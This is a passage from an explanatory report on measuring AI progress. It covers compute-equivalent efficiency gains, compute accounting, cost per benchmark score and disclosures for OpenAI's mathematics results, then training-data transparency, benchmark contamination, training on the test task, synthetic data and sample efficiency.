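| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might give only a 20-fold gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, unmeasured innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

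The paper's first version put the total at 6,930-fold, and the revision halved it. Such a large change is not surprising, because the 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models more than 2,000 times smaller than Chinchilla, and a slight error in either slope grows with the distance extrapolated. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Their formula assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so the gain hardly changes with size, rising from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. If the transformer's advantage did grow with model size, that growth would have appeared in their results as an effect of time. The two results are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, and the direct comparison of the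 two designs is better evidence that scale matters, even if the figure of 352 is wrong.

Because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from the paper's first version for 2017 to 2025. The gain over that period is 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time rises from about seven months to about 13. If compute were instead frozen at today's budgets, developers would keep the large gains they already have, but those gains would stop growing and further progress would have to come from new ideas.

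### Why a single gain figure can mislead

Suppose two invented methods have these curves, where C is training compute and excess loss is the loss above the irreducible minimum:

old method: excess loss = 2 × (C/10^20)^(−0.05)

new method: excess loss = 2 × (C/10^20)^(−0.0625)

The curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. Below that, the old method is better.

| Excess loss to reach | Old method | New method | Compute-equivalent gain |
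|---|---|---|---|
| 3.56 | 10^15 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 0.1 |
| 2.00 | 10^20 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 1 |
| 1.12 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10 |
| 0.63 | 10^30 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 100 |

A university group testing the new method at 10^16 FLOP would correctly find it ten times worse and might well abandon it, while a company testing it at 10^24 FLOP would correctly announce a tenfold gain. A forecaster who then applied the company's figure to a run of 10^28 FLOP would underestimate effective compute by a factor of ten. Real curves can cross as well. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

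The gain at a stated 10^24 FLOP has two values, depending on whether the old or the new method uses that compute. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's compute and ask how much the old one would need, which gives 10^25 FLOP and a gain of 10. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's compute and ask how much the new one would need, which gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and a gain of 6.3. The two definitions would agree if the gain were the same at every scale.

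A growing gain can also look like a series of inventions. In the table, a company that adopted the new method and never improved it would see its gain over the old one rise from 10 to 100 just by buying more compute. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixtures of experts trained on ever larger amounts of compute. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

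A paper that reports a gain should therefore name the reference method and the compute at which it made the comparison, and preferably give the gain at two scales. Readers can check and cautiously extend a claim such as "threefold at 10^21 FLOP and fivefold at 10^23, against an ordinary transformer with the same data and tuning", but they can't do so with "five times more efficient" alone.

### Which compute to count

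The ratio also depends on which kinds of compute it includes. Suppose two models, A and B, reach the same score. The table adds one kind of compute at a time, in units of 10^24 FLOP, and the model with the lower total changes with each row.

| Compute added | A | B | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | A |
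| Experiments and failed runs | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 | B |
| Training of a teacher model | 0 | 8 | 10 | 17 | A |
| Answering 100 billion questions | 20 | 5 | 30 | 22 | B |

Any comparison of task scores should count the compute used for reinforcement learning, since it is part of how the model learned to do the tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Someone who counted only pretraining would record this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, although the reasoning models also used compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers.

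A claim about how much compute a discovery took has to include the experiments, but their compute is hard to divide among models. If one set of experiments served three released models, attributing all of its compute to each model would count it three times.

A student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, has 100 billion active parameters and generated a trillion tokens for a student whose own training took 10^24 FLOP. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating the text took 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's compute is 10^24 FLOP if we count only its own training, 1.2 × 10^24 if we add generating the text, and 1.0 × 10^26 if we also add the teacher's training. A rival trained from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP used more compute than the student by the first two measures, but about a twentieth as much by the third.

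The middle figure is the most useful for a developer who already has the teacher, while the largest is the right one for judging whether a laboratory could have produced the student without a stronger model to copy from. The paper should at least name the teacher and report how many teacher-generated tokens the student was trained on, so that readers can calculate either figure.

Inference compute is harder to include in a single total because it depends on how much people use the model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats training and inference compute as joint drivers of capability, and a developer can often substitute one for the other. In the table, both models have 50 billion active parameters, but A writes 2,000 tokens per answer and B writes 500, so A uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer and B uses 5 × 10^13. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this difference is negligible next to training compute,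 and A keeps its lead. B overtakes A only after about 47 billion answers.

It is better to report inference compute per answer, listed separately alongside the training total. The figure should include every attempt used to produce the answer. If a system writes 64 solutions and submits the most common one, its compute per answer is 64 times that of a single solution, and its score isn't comparable with that of a system that gets one try.

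### Falling cost per score

Outsiders can usually see a model's price even when they can't see its compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Individual cases can therefore be very far from the average.

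Earlier estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices for a fixed level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. In another, the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. Anyone citing a rate at which AI is getting cheaper needs to name the test and the score.

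The 13-fold fall is in the price of running a model that reaches a given score, while the 2.8-fold yearly gain in pretraining is in the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. Comparing them therefore can't show that progress has sped up, because prices can fall without any change in the compute used. As an invented example, suppose that in one year chips become 1.4 times cheaper per FLOP, the provider gets 1.5 times as much work out of each chip, and competition forces it to cut its markup, which lowers prices by another factor of 1.5. Together these changes lower the price 3.2-fold, so a 13-fold fall would need only a fourfold cut in compute per answer.

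Training compute can even rise while the price of using a model falls. Under the corrected scaling law, a model half of Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. A developer that expects many customers will make that trade. It would look like pure progress on a chart of prices, which omits the extra training compute.

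Prices per token are a further problem because one model may write ten times as many tokens as another to answer the same question. Epoch AI avoided this in its science example by using cost per question. A company can also sell below cost to win customers, or charge a premium for its newest model.

Results on fixed hardware provide a check on prices that discounts can't distort. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Such a card has a known speed and memory, so its owner can work out the most compute an answer could have taken. This suggests that much of the fall in price reflects a real fall in the compute needed per answer, though it doesn't show how much.

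Companies' total compute use can grow even as answers get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in one quarter.

### What a "per result" figure needs: OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and its output fell into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives the average compute per result as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

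Three hours is remarkably little for an open problem in mathematics. To compare it with another system's figure, a reader would need to know how many problems the model attempted, how many times it tried each one, how much compute each try used, and how people chose the problems and the answers.

| Needed | What OpenAI disclosed | What its announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 | How hard the unsolved ones were |
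| Attempts per problem | Most results came from one prompt to one agent | The number of runs, for solved and unsolved problems |
| Compute per attempt | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | FLOP, and the compute spent on failures |
| Human selection | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results | How people chose the problems and the answers |

The number of problems attempted is the most valuable of these disclosures because it gives a success rate of about 9%. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained the next day that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the model's design or its training. This is true of the design and training, but the overall failure rate follows from the 4,000 problems attempted.

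Including the failures greatly increases the compute per result. An average over results, taken literally, covers only the problems the model solved. If the other 3,600 or so also took three hours each, the whole project used 12,000 hours, or 32 per result. The model may well run longer when it is stuck, and at ten hours per failure the figure rises to about 100 hours per result.

The average also depends on what counts as a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. If we count only full solutions, and three hours for every failure, the average rises from 32 hours to 51. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the average much.

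*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out extensive human steering in those cases, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made, because anyone can run the same prompt many times and keep the best answer.

Hours of ChatGPT Pro are also hard to convert into compute. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours correspond to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, and conclude that the model cannot have worked as a swarm of 10,000 agents. Converting tokens into FLOP requires the number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published for this model. If we arbitrarily assume 100 billion, the range would be 2 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP per result.

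Training would add far more compute than that. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, divided among 372 results, comes to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, at least 600,000 times as much. Attributing all of a general-purpose model's training to its mathematics would be unreasonable, because the same model can also write code and answer letters. But it would be just as unreasonable to leave out the training of a rival system built only to prove theorems. It is fairest to give the two figures separately and say what else the model is for.

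OpenAI's earlier releases disclosed less. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* priced the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. An early version of the company's Astra model found the solutions, but the paper used the price of another model, Sol, so the figure is a token count expressed in dollars. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. If it had failed on 90 others at $200 each, each solution would have cost $2,000.

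Human judgment played a larger part in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which describes ten attempted proofs for a public challenge, produced with some manual interaction. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. The total should include the compute used for the rejected attempts and, in a looser sense, the work of the mathematicians who judged the proofs. Producing several answers for experts to choose from is a different achievement from getting the first answer right.

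The choice of problems may matter even more. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% success rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A harder set of problems could account for the whole difference, even if the model did not get worse. For the same reason, comparing two companies' figures for compute per theorem is of little use unless both models attempted the same problems.

A week before the October release, an advisory group on mathematics and AI (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study asked for nearly all the missing items. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, recommends that laboratories publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. For a large batch, it also recommends reporting how many comparable problems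 the model failed to solve and how the laboratory chose the problems. OpenAI says it drew on this advice, and it published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten of its 372 results.

AGMAI does not ask for the number of attempts or the compute in FLOP, and a comparison between systems needs both. An invented statement that covers everything could be this short:

> We took all 400 problems from a public list and ran the model twice on each, for at most five hours a run. It solved 40. The 800 runs took 6 × 10^20 FLOP in total, including failures, or 1.5 × 10^19 per solved problem. A proof-checking program accepted or rejected each answer, so nobody chose among them. Checking took another 10^20 FLOP. These figures exclude the model's training, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and served many other purposes.

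## What a statement about training data can show

Two models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal if one learned from better text. Developers' disclosures about their training data range from a single number to a downloadable copy of the full dataset, and each extra level of detail lets a reader answer another question.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
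| Token count | With the parameter count, how much compute did training take? | Whether the text was any good |
| List of sources | Could the model have met this subject, language or benchmark? | How much it read from each source |
| Mixture (each source's share) | What did the developer emphasise? | Which documents survived filtering |
| Processing | How did the developer select and clean the text? | Whether the filters worked as described |
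| The data itself | Can other people check all this, or repeat the training? | Why the developer chose it |

Training a given model on 2 trillion tokens takes the same compute whether the tokens come from textbooks or spam. A source list such as "web pages, code and scientific papers" could describe training data that is mostly code or data that contains hardly any. Even each source's share of the data can mislead, because two teams can each take 70% of their text from Common Crawl and keep quite different pages.

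The reasons behind choices of training data are the hardest thing to learn. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look tidy. For instance, outsiders don't know how the large companies' web crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

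### How much recent progress came from better data

An experiment published in September 2026 measured how much the choice of text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took one public dataset and one published recipe for a language model (its design, optimiser and training settings). The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from far larger crawls and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

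The experimenters trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and drew curves from repeated runs at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They tokenized text the same way every time and looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget.

They could not compare the models by each model's loss on held-out text from its own dataset, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. They instead used OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the score curves.

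| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer datasets | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Newer recipes | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both together | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

The six-year gains for datasets and recipes are for 10^19 FLOP, and the combined gain is the yearly rate compounded over six years. The experimenters conclude that better data contributed 3.24 times as much as better models (12.0 divided by 3.7). They also describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed amount for the dataset and another for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores.

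The compute savings overlap heavily, though. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined saving is only 15-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a team already using the 2025 dataset would gain only about another 1.25-fold from the 2025 recipe, while a team already using the recipe would gain about fourfold from the dataset. The dataset saves more in either order, but a single ratio such as 3.24 doesn't show how much the order matters.

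The largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and there are good reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. Small models have little spare capacity, so junk in the training data harms them more. Many improvements in model design keep huge runs stable or make them practical on thousands of chips, which is unnecessary for small runs. The experimenters themselves think model research was valuable mainly because it made more compute usable. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves less text, which the model must then train on many times.

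The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a dataset with 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests knowledge of ordinary English web prose. The NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP but had a lower loss on a common set of educational web pages. Using perplexity throughout would have avoided the quirks of multiple-choice tests, but it would also have favoured whichever dataset most resembled the chosen text.

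Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl, so the progress came from better extraction and filtering, not from collecting more data. When forecasters separate compute from know-how, the 12-fold gain belongs with know-how.

A statement about training data also does not settle what explains the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between the gains from the innovations they measured and the 22,000-fold historical estimate. Some readers thought better data explained the gap, but Fogelson, a co-author, replied in an online discussion that the team does not claim that data must fill it.

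### Train-test overlap

Newer datasets could also raise benchmark scores by containing the test questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 are in the training data. A model that gets 50% of the new questions and 90% of the other 200 right will score 58%, eight points higher than on the new questions alone. Scoring the model with and without the 200 questions would show this gap, but part of it may exist because questions that circulate widely online are easier.

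The usual search looks for exact matches, such as any run of 13 words that appears in both a training document and a test question. This is cheap enough to do on trillions of tokens, but a paraphrase defeats it. Take this invented question:

> Ana has 12 apples and gives a third of them to Ben. How many are left?

A training document might contain this version:

> Ben gets a third of the dozen apples Ana picked. How many does she keep?

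The two questions share no more than three consecutive words, yet anyone who has memorised the answer to one can answer the other.

Developers can catch more paraphrases by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finding the closest pairs, and having a person or a language model judge them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that combines exact matching, near-duplicate retrieval and an assessment of meaning. The search covers 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, a manageable total of about five million pairs. A team that starts from an existing model would also need to search that model's pretraining data, which it usually can't do.

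OLMo 3 is one of the few models whose training data anyone can search. Researchers compared 1% of its pretraining text, and all of its fine-tuning data, with several benchmarks. For every problem they checked in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they found at least one training example equivalent in meaning. They found such examples for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of 70% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, which an ordinary word-for-word search would have caught. Converting the text into numbers took two days on eight H100s. Converting all the pretraining data would take up to 200 days on the same chips, or about 38,000 chip-hours, which most developers of large models could easily supply.

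The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on those questions, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. Its score hardly changed on a similar test from a different source. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave no gain, while training on rewritten MBPP exercises also helped on another programming test. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, had written the worked answers used in the fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from imitating its reasoning.

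The usual check for contamination, which compares scores with and without the questions that match the training data, can miss some of the inflation. If training on those questions also raises the score on the rest of the benchmark, both scores will be too high, even if they agree closely.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". It includes adding questions and answers to the pretraining text and choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They regard the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and ask how much it distorts comparisons.

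They tested 56 base models (models that have had pretraining only) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models released before and after November 2023, they fitted this formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

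The adjustment gives every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

| Comparison at equal compute | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
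|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer against older models | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K, newer against older models | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU, older models with practice against the same models without | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| GSM8K, older models with practice against the same models without | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers gave some older models practice, which produced a gap much like the real one. They then gave all the models more practice, which removed the gap.

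Another of their experiments shows that memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. In the usual test on ARC, a set of school science questions, a model judges how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, without seeing the options listed. Newer models had no real advantage in this format, but they led by 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, while skill at picking a letter would help only in the second.

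Some differences remain after the adjustment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of compute and measured how much newer models had raised it. After adjustment, the improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K. Newer models also tend to be smaller for the same training compute. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matches Llama 2 70B and costs much less to run.

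Compute also predicts scores better when models have had equal practice, because much of the scatter came from differences in preparation. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU score to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before the practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples.

These results cast doubt on the 12-fold data gain. The makers of UltraFineWeb filtered it with a classifier trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance. If they judged performance on multiple-choice tests, training on the dataset is partly practice for OLMES. The experimenters could check this with fairly little compute by fine-tuning all 49 models on the same multiple-choice questions and scoring them again. I expect the data gain would shrink, though nothing published so far indicates by how much.

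The adjustment has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one solved example:

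1. The model practises on that example, with a reward for the right answer, until it has learned the format.
2. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times each. The training program never sees the correct answers and rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After all the models received the same additional training, the gap nearly vanished. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers also trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, with almost the same results.

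Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. However, the practice they give models is itself a form of reinforcement learning, so the result could equally mean that a short run of reinforcement learning brings out most of what longer runs do. Someone who uses the base model without further training still gets worse answers.

However, models trained on a stronger model's answers, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, still scored higher after the adjustment. They had evidently gained more than familiarity with the test, and a count of their training tokens would not show that gain.

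### Why synthetic data makes a token count harder to read

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. When that model is stronger than the one being trained, each token can carry the results of computation done elsewhere, as with the student whose teacher took a hundred times as much compute to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this kind of copying explains most of the recent fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability. If so, token counts leave out the main reason many small models perform well.

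Synthetic data also blurs the line between new and repeated text. Suppose a developer has 0.5 trillion tokens of good documents and has a model rewrite each one in four ways. Together, the originals and rewrites come to 2.5 trillion tokens, with almost no repeated sentences. The developer could honestly report 2.5 trillion unique tokens, but a sceptic might call it 0.5 trillion tokens used five times. Which description is closer to the truth depends on how much the rewriting model added, and the paper that reports the 12-fold figure lists this as an open question.

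In reinforcement learning, a paper could report the size of the training data as either the number of tokens in the problems or the number in the model's attempts to solve them. If a model tries each of 100,000 problems 64 times, with 200 tokens per problem and 5,000 per attempt, the problems contain 20 million tokens and the attempts contain 32 billion, 1,600 times as many.

Synthetic data can also introduce benchmark overlap. A teacher model whose training data included a benchmark may reproduce the questions in new words, which an exact-match search of the student's data will miss. Web pages collected in recent years also contain a lot of unlabelled chatbot text, so developers can't count all of their synthetic data. They can count what they generated or bought, and they should also describe the source material given to the model that wrote it.

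### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires every developer to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and it is much less useful for studying capability.

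| Subject | What developers must give | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands | The token count |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Each one's share |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Who supplied it, and how much |
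| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | The amount |
| Processing | How they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | How they selected text to improve capability |

The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000. OpenAI ticked the top band for GPT-6 Astra, as it had for GPT-5.2 nine months earlier, so a reader can't tell whether the amount of data grew. The figure also describes the dataset before training begins and doesn't count repeated passes, so even an exact number would not be enough for the 6ND formula.

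The exemption for text selection is the most unfortunate one for researchers, since the 12-fold gain seems to have come from filtering. The template also has no question about train-test overlap. The most helpful entry for checking this is the latest month of data collection, which at least rules out overlap with later benchmarks.

Developers were slow to comply. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, and none from the leading companies. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers point out that small open-source teams had complied, which makes it hard for rich companies to argue that the duty is too burdensome.

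Most of the summaries appeared around or after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The figure of 46 is preliminary, and some of the gaps may not be breaches, because one summary can cover several models. OpenAI, for instance, states that its summary for GPT-5.5 also applies to later releases in that model's lifecycle.

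The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to the people it is meant to help.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
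| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A middling grade usually means that the developer filled in the form but gave few details. The AI Accountability Lab notes that GPT-5.5's summary follows the template's structure and loses points mainly for general answers where the template encourages detail. In August, the lab had found no developer that listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which edition, so nobody can check whether the data included a particular page or benchmark.

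The AI Office has begun to press developers for more information and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires a high-level summary under twelve headings. Orr calls the early results broad and vague.

Stricter enforcement would get the domain lists published, but not a token count or the data mixture, because the template doesn't require them. The Commission can revise the template, and a token count would be easy to add, since developers that follow the code of practice already prepare one for the AI Office.

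## Sample efficiency and what reported data says about it

Sample efficiency is measured by the number of examples a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and a system that needs fewer is more sample-efficient. An example might be a word of text, a labelled picture or a move in a game, so a paper has to state its unit. A token count gives the amount of text a model was trained on, which may be far more than it needed to reach that level.

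### Why one score at one data size is not enough

Suppose two invented systems learn to classify X-rays, and their developers test each one after training on different numbers of labelled images.

| Labelled images | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 72% | 90% |

A reaches 60% with 10,000 images, while B needs about 52,000 (interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale), so A is about five times as efficient at that target. At 72%, B is about eight times as efficient, because it needs about 130,000 images and A needs a million. If both papers reported only the 100,000-image result, the systems would look equally efficient.

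One accuracy figure and one dataset size aren't enough to determine how efficient even a single system is. B might have reached 90% after 300,000 images and gained nothing from the other 700,000, but only a test at 300,000 would show that.

A paper that makes a claim about sample efficiency should report:

- Scores at several data sizes, preferably from separate training runs. Developers usually shrink the training steps towards the end of a run, so a snapshot taken halfway through tends to do worse than a model whose whole run was planned for half the data.
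- The number of unique examples and the number of passes over them. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, criticises the Chinchilla scaling law for treating the two as one quantity.
- Any earlier training, including the training of other models that wrote or graded the examples.
- The compute, because a developer can often use more of it to get by with less data.

With curves for both methods, a reader can calculate how much data the new method saves. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) find how much data the old method would need to match the new method's result, then divide that by the amount the new method used. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain with data in place of compute, and like that gain, it depends on the target. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) reports that its token-efficiency figure depended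 heavily on the training step chosen as the cutoff, and favors a measure that covers the whole loss curve.

### What children hear and what models read

By early adolescence, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which at 1.3 tokens per word is about 115,000 times as many words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the same two totals but describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, when it is just over five. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at four or five.

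The child's word total is a rough extrapolation. According to the online essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it comes from a study of children up to age four, who heard a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12, and researchers round that figure up.

The model's total has a more serious flaw, because it is the amount of data Meta used, and nobody knows how much less would have been enough. BabyLM, a research contest on learning from small amounts of text, makes the comparison with Chinchilla and gets a ratio of well over 10,000. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives a ratio about ten times higher because Meta chose to use more data, so the increase doesn't show whether Llama 3 learned less efficiently.

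One objection to comparing the totals is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that the genome is too small to store that learning. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution could still have found a very good way of learning, since a procedure takes much less space to store than knowledge. That would help explain why children need so little text, but it would not add to the amount they take in.

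Earlier experience is harder to dismiss. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognize the ladders, keys or enemies. Their finishing time rose from under two minutes to more than 20, because much of their usual speed had come from what they already knew.

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies have collected billions of miles of driving data, but the teenager has also spent more than 16 years learning how objects and people move. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that this makes the comparison unfair, but points out that no known algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has tested it, but one essayist thinks there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system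 could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. That would be less total experience than the teenager has, but far more driving experience.

Patel also points out that even after a model has finished pretraining, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single office skill, and that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. This is better evidence about sample efficiency than the raw totals because both the model and the student start with broad knowledge. But it still reflects how many examples companies buy, which may be more than they need if examples are cheap compared with the value of the skill.

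Another objection is that children also learn through their senses. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. At four bits of information per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10^13 bits, so the child has taken in 40 times as much. However, Byrnes and Patel point out that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, even though they lack nearly all of this input. Most of what the eyes send is also repetitive. Counting only words therefore leaves out some of what children learn from, but sensory data can't explain why they need so few words.

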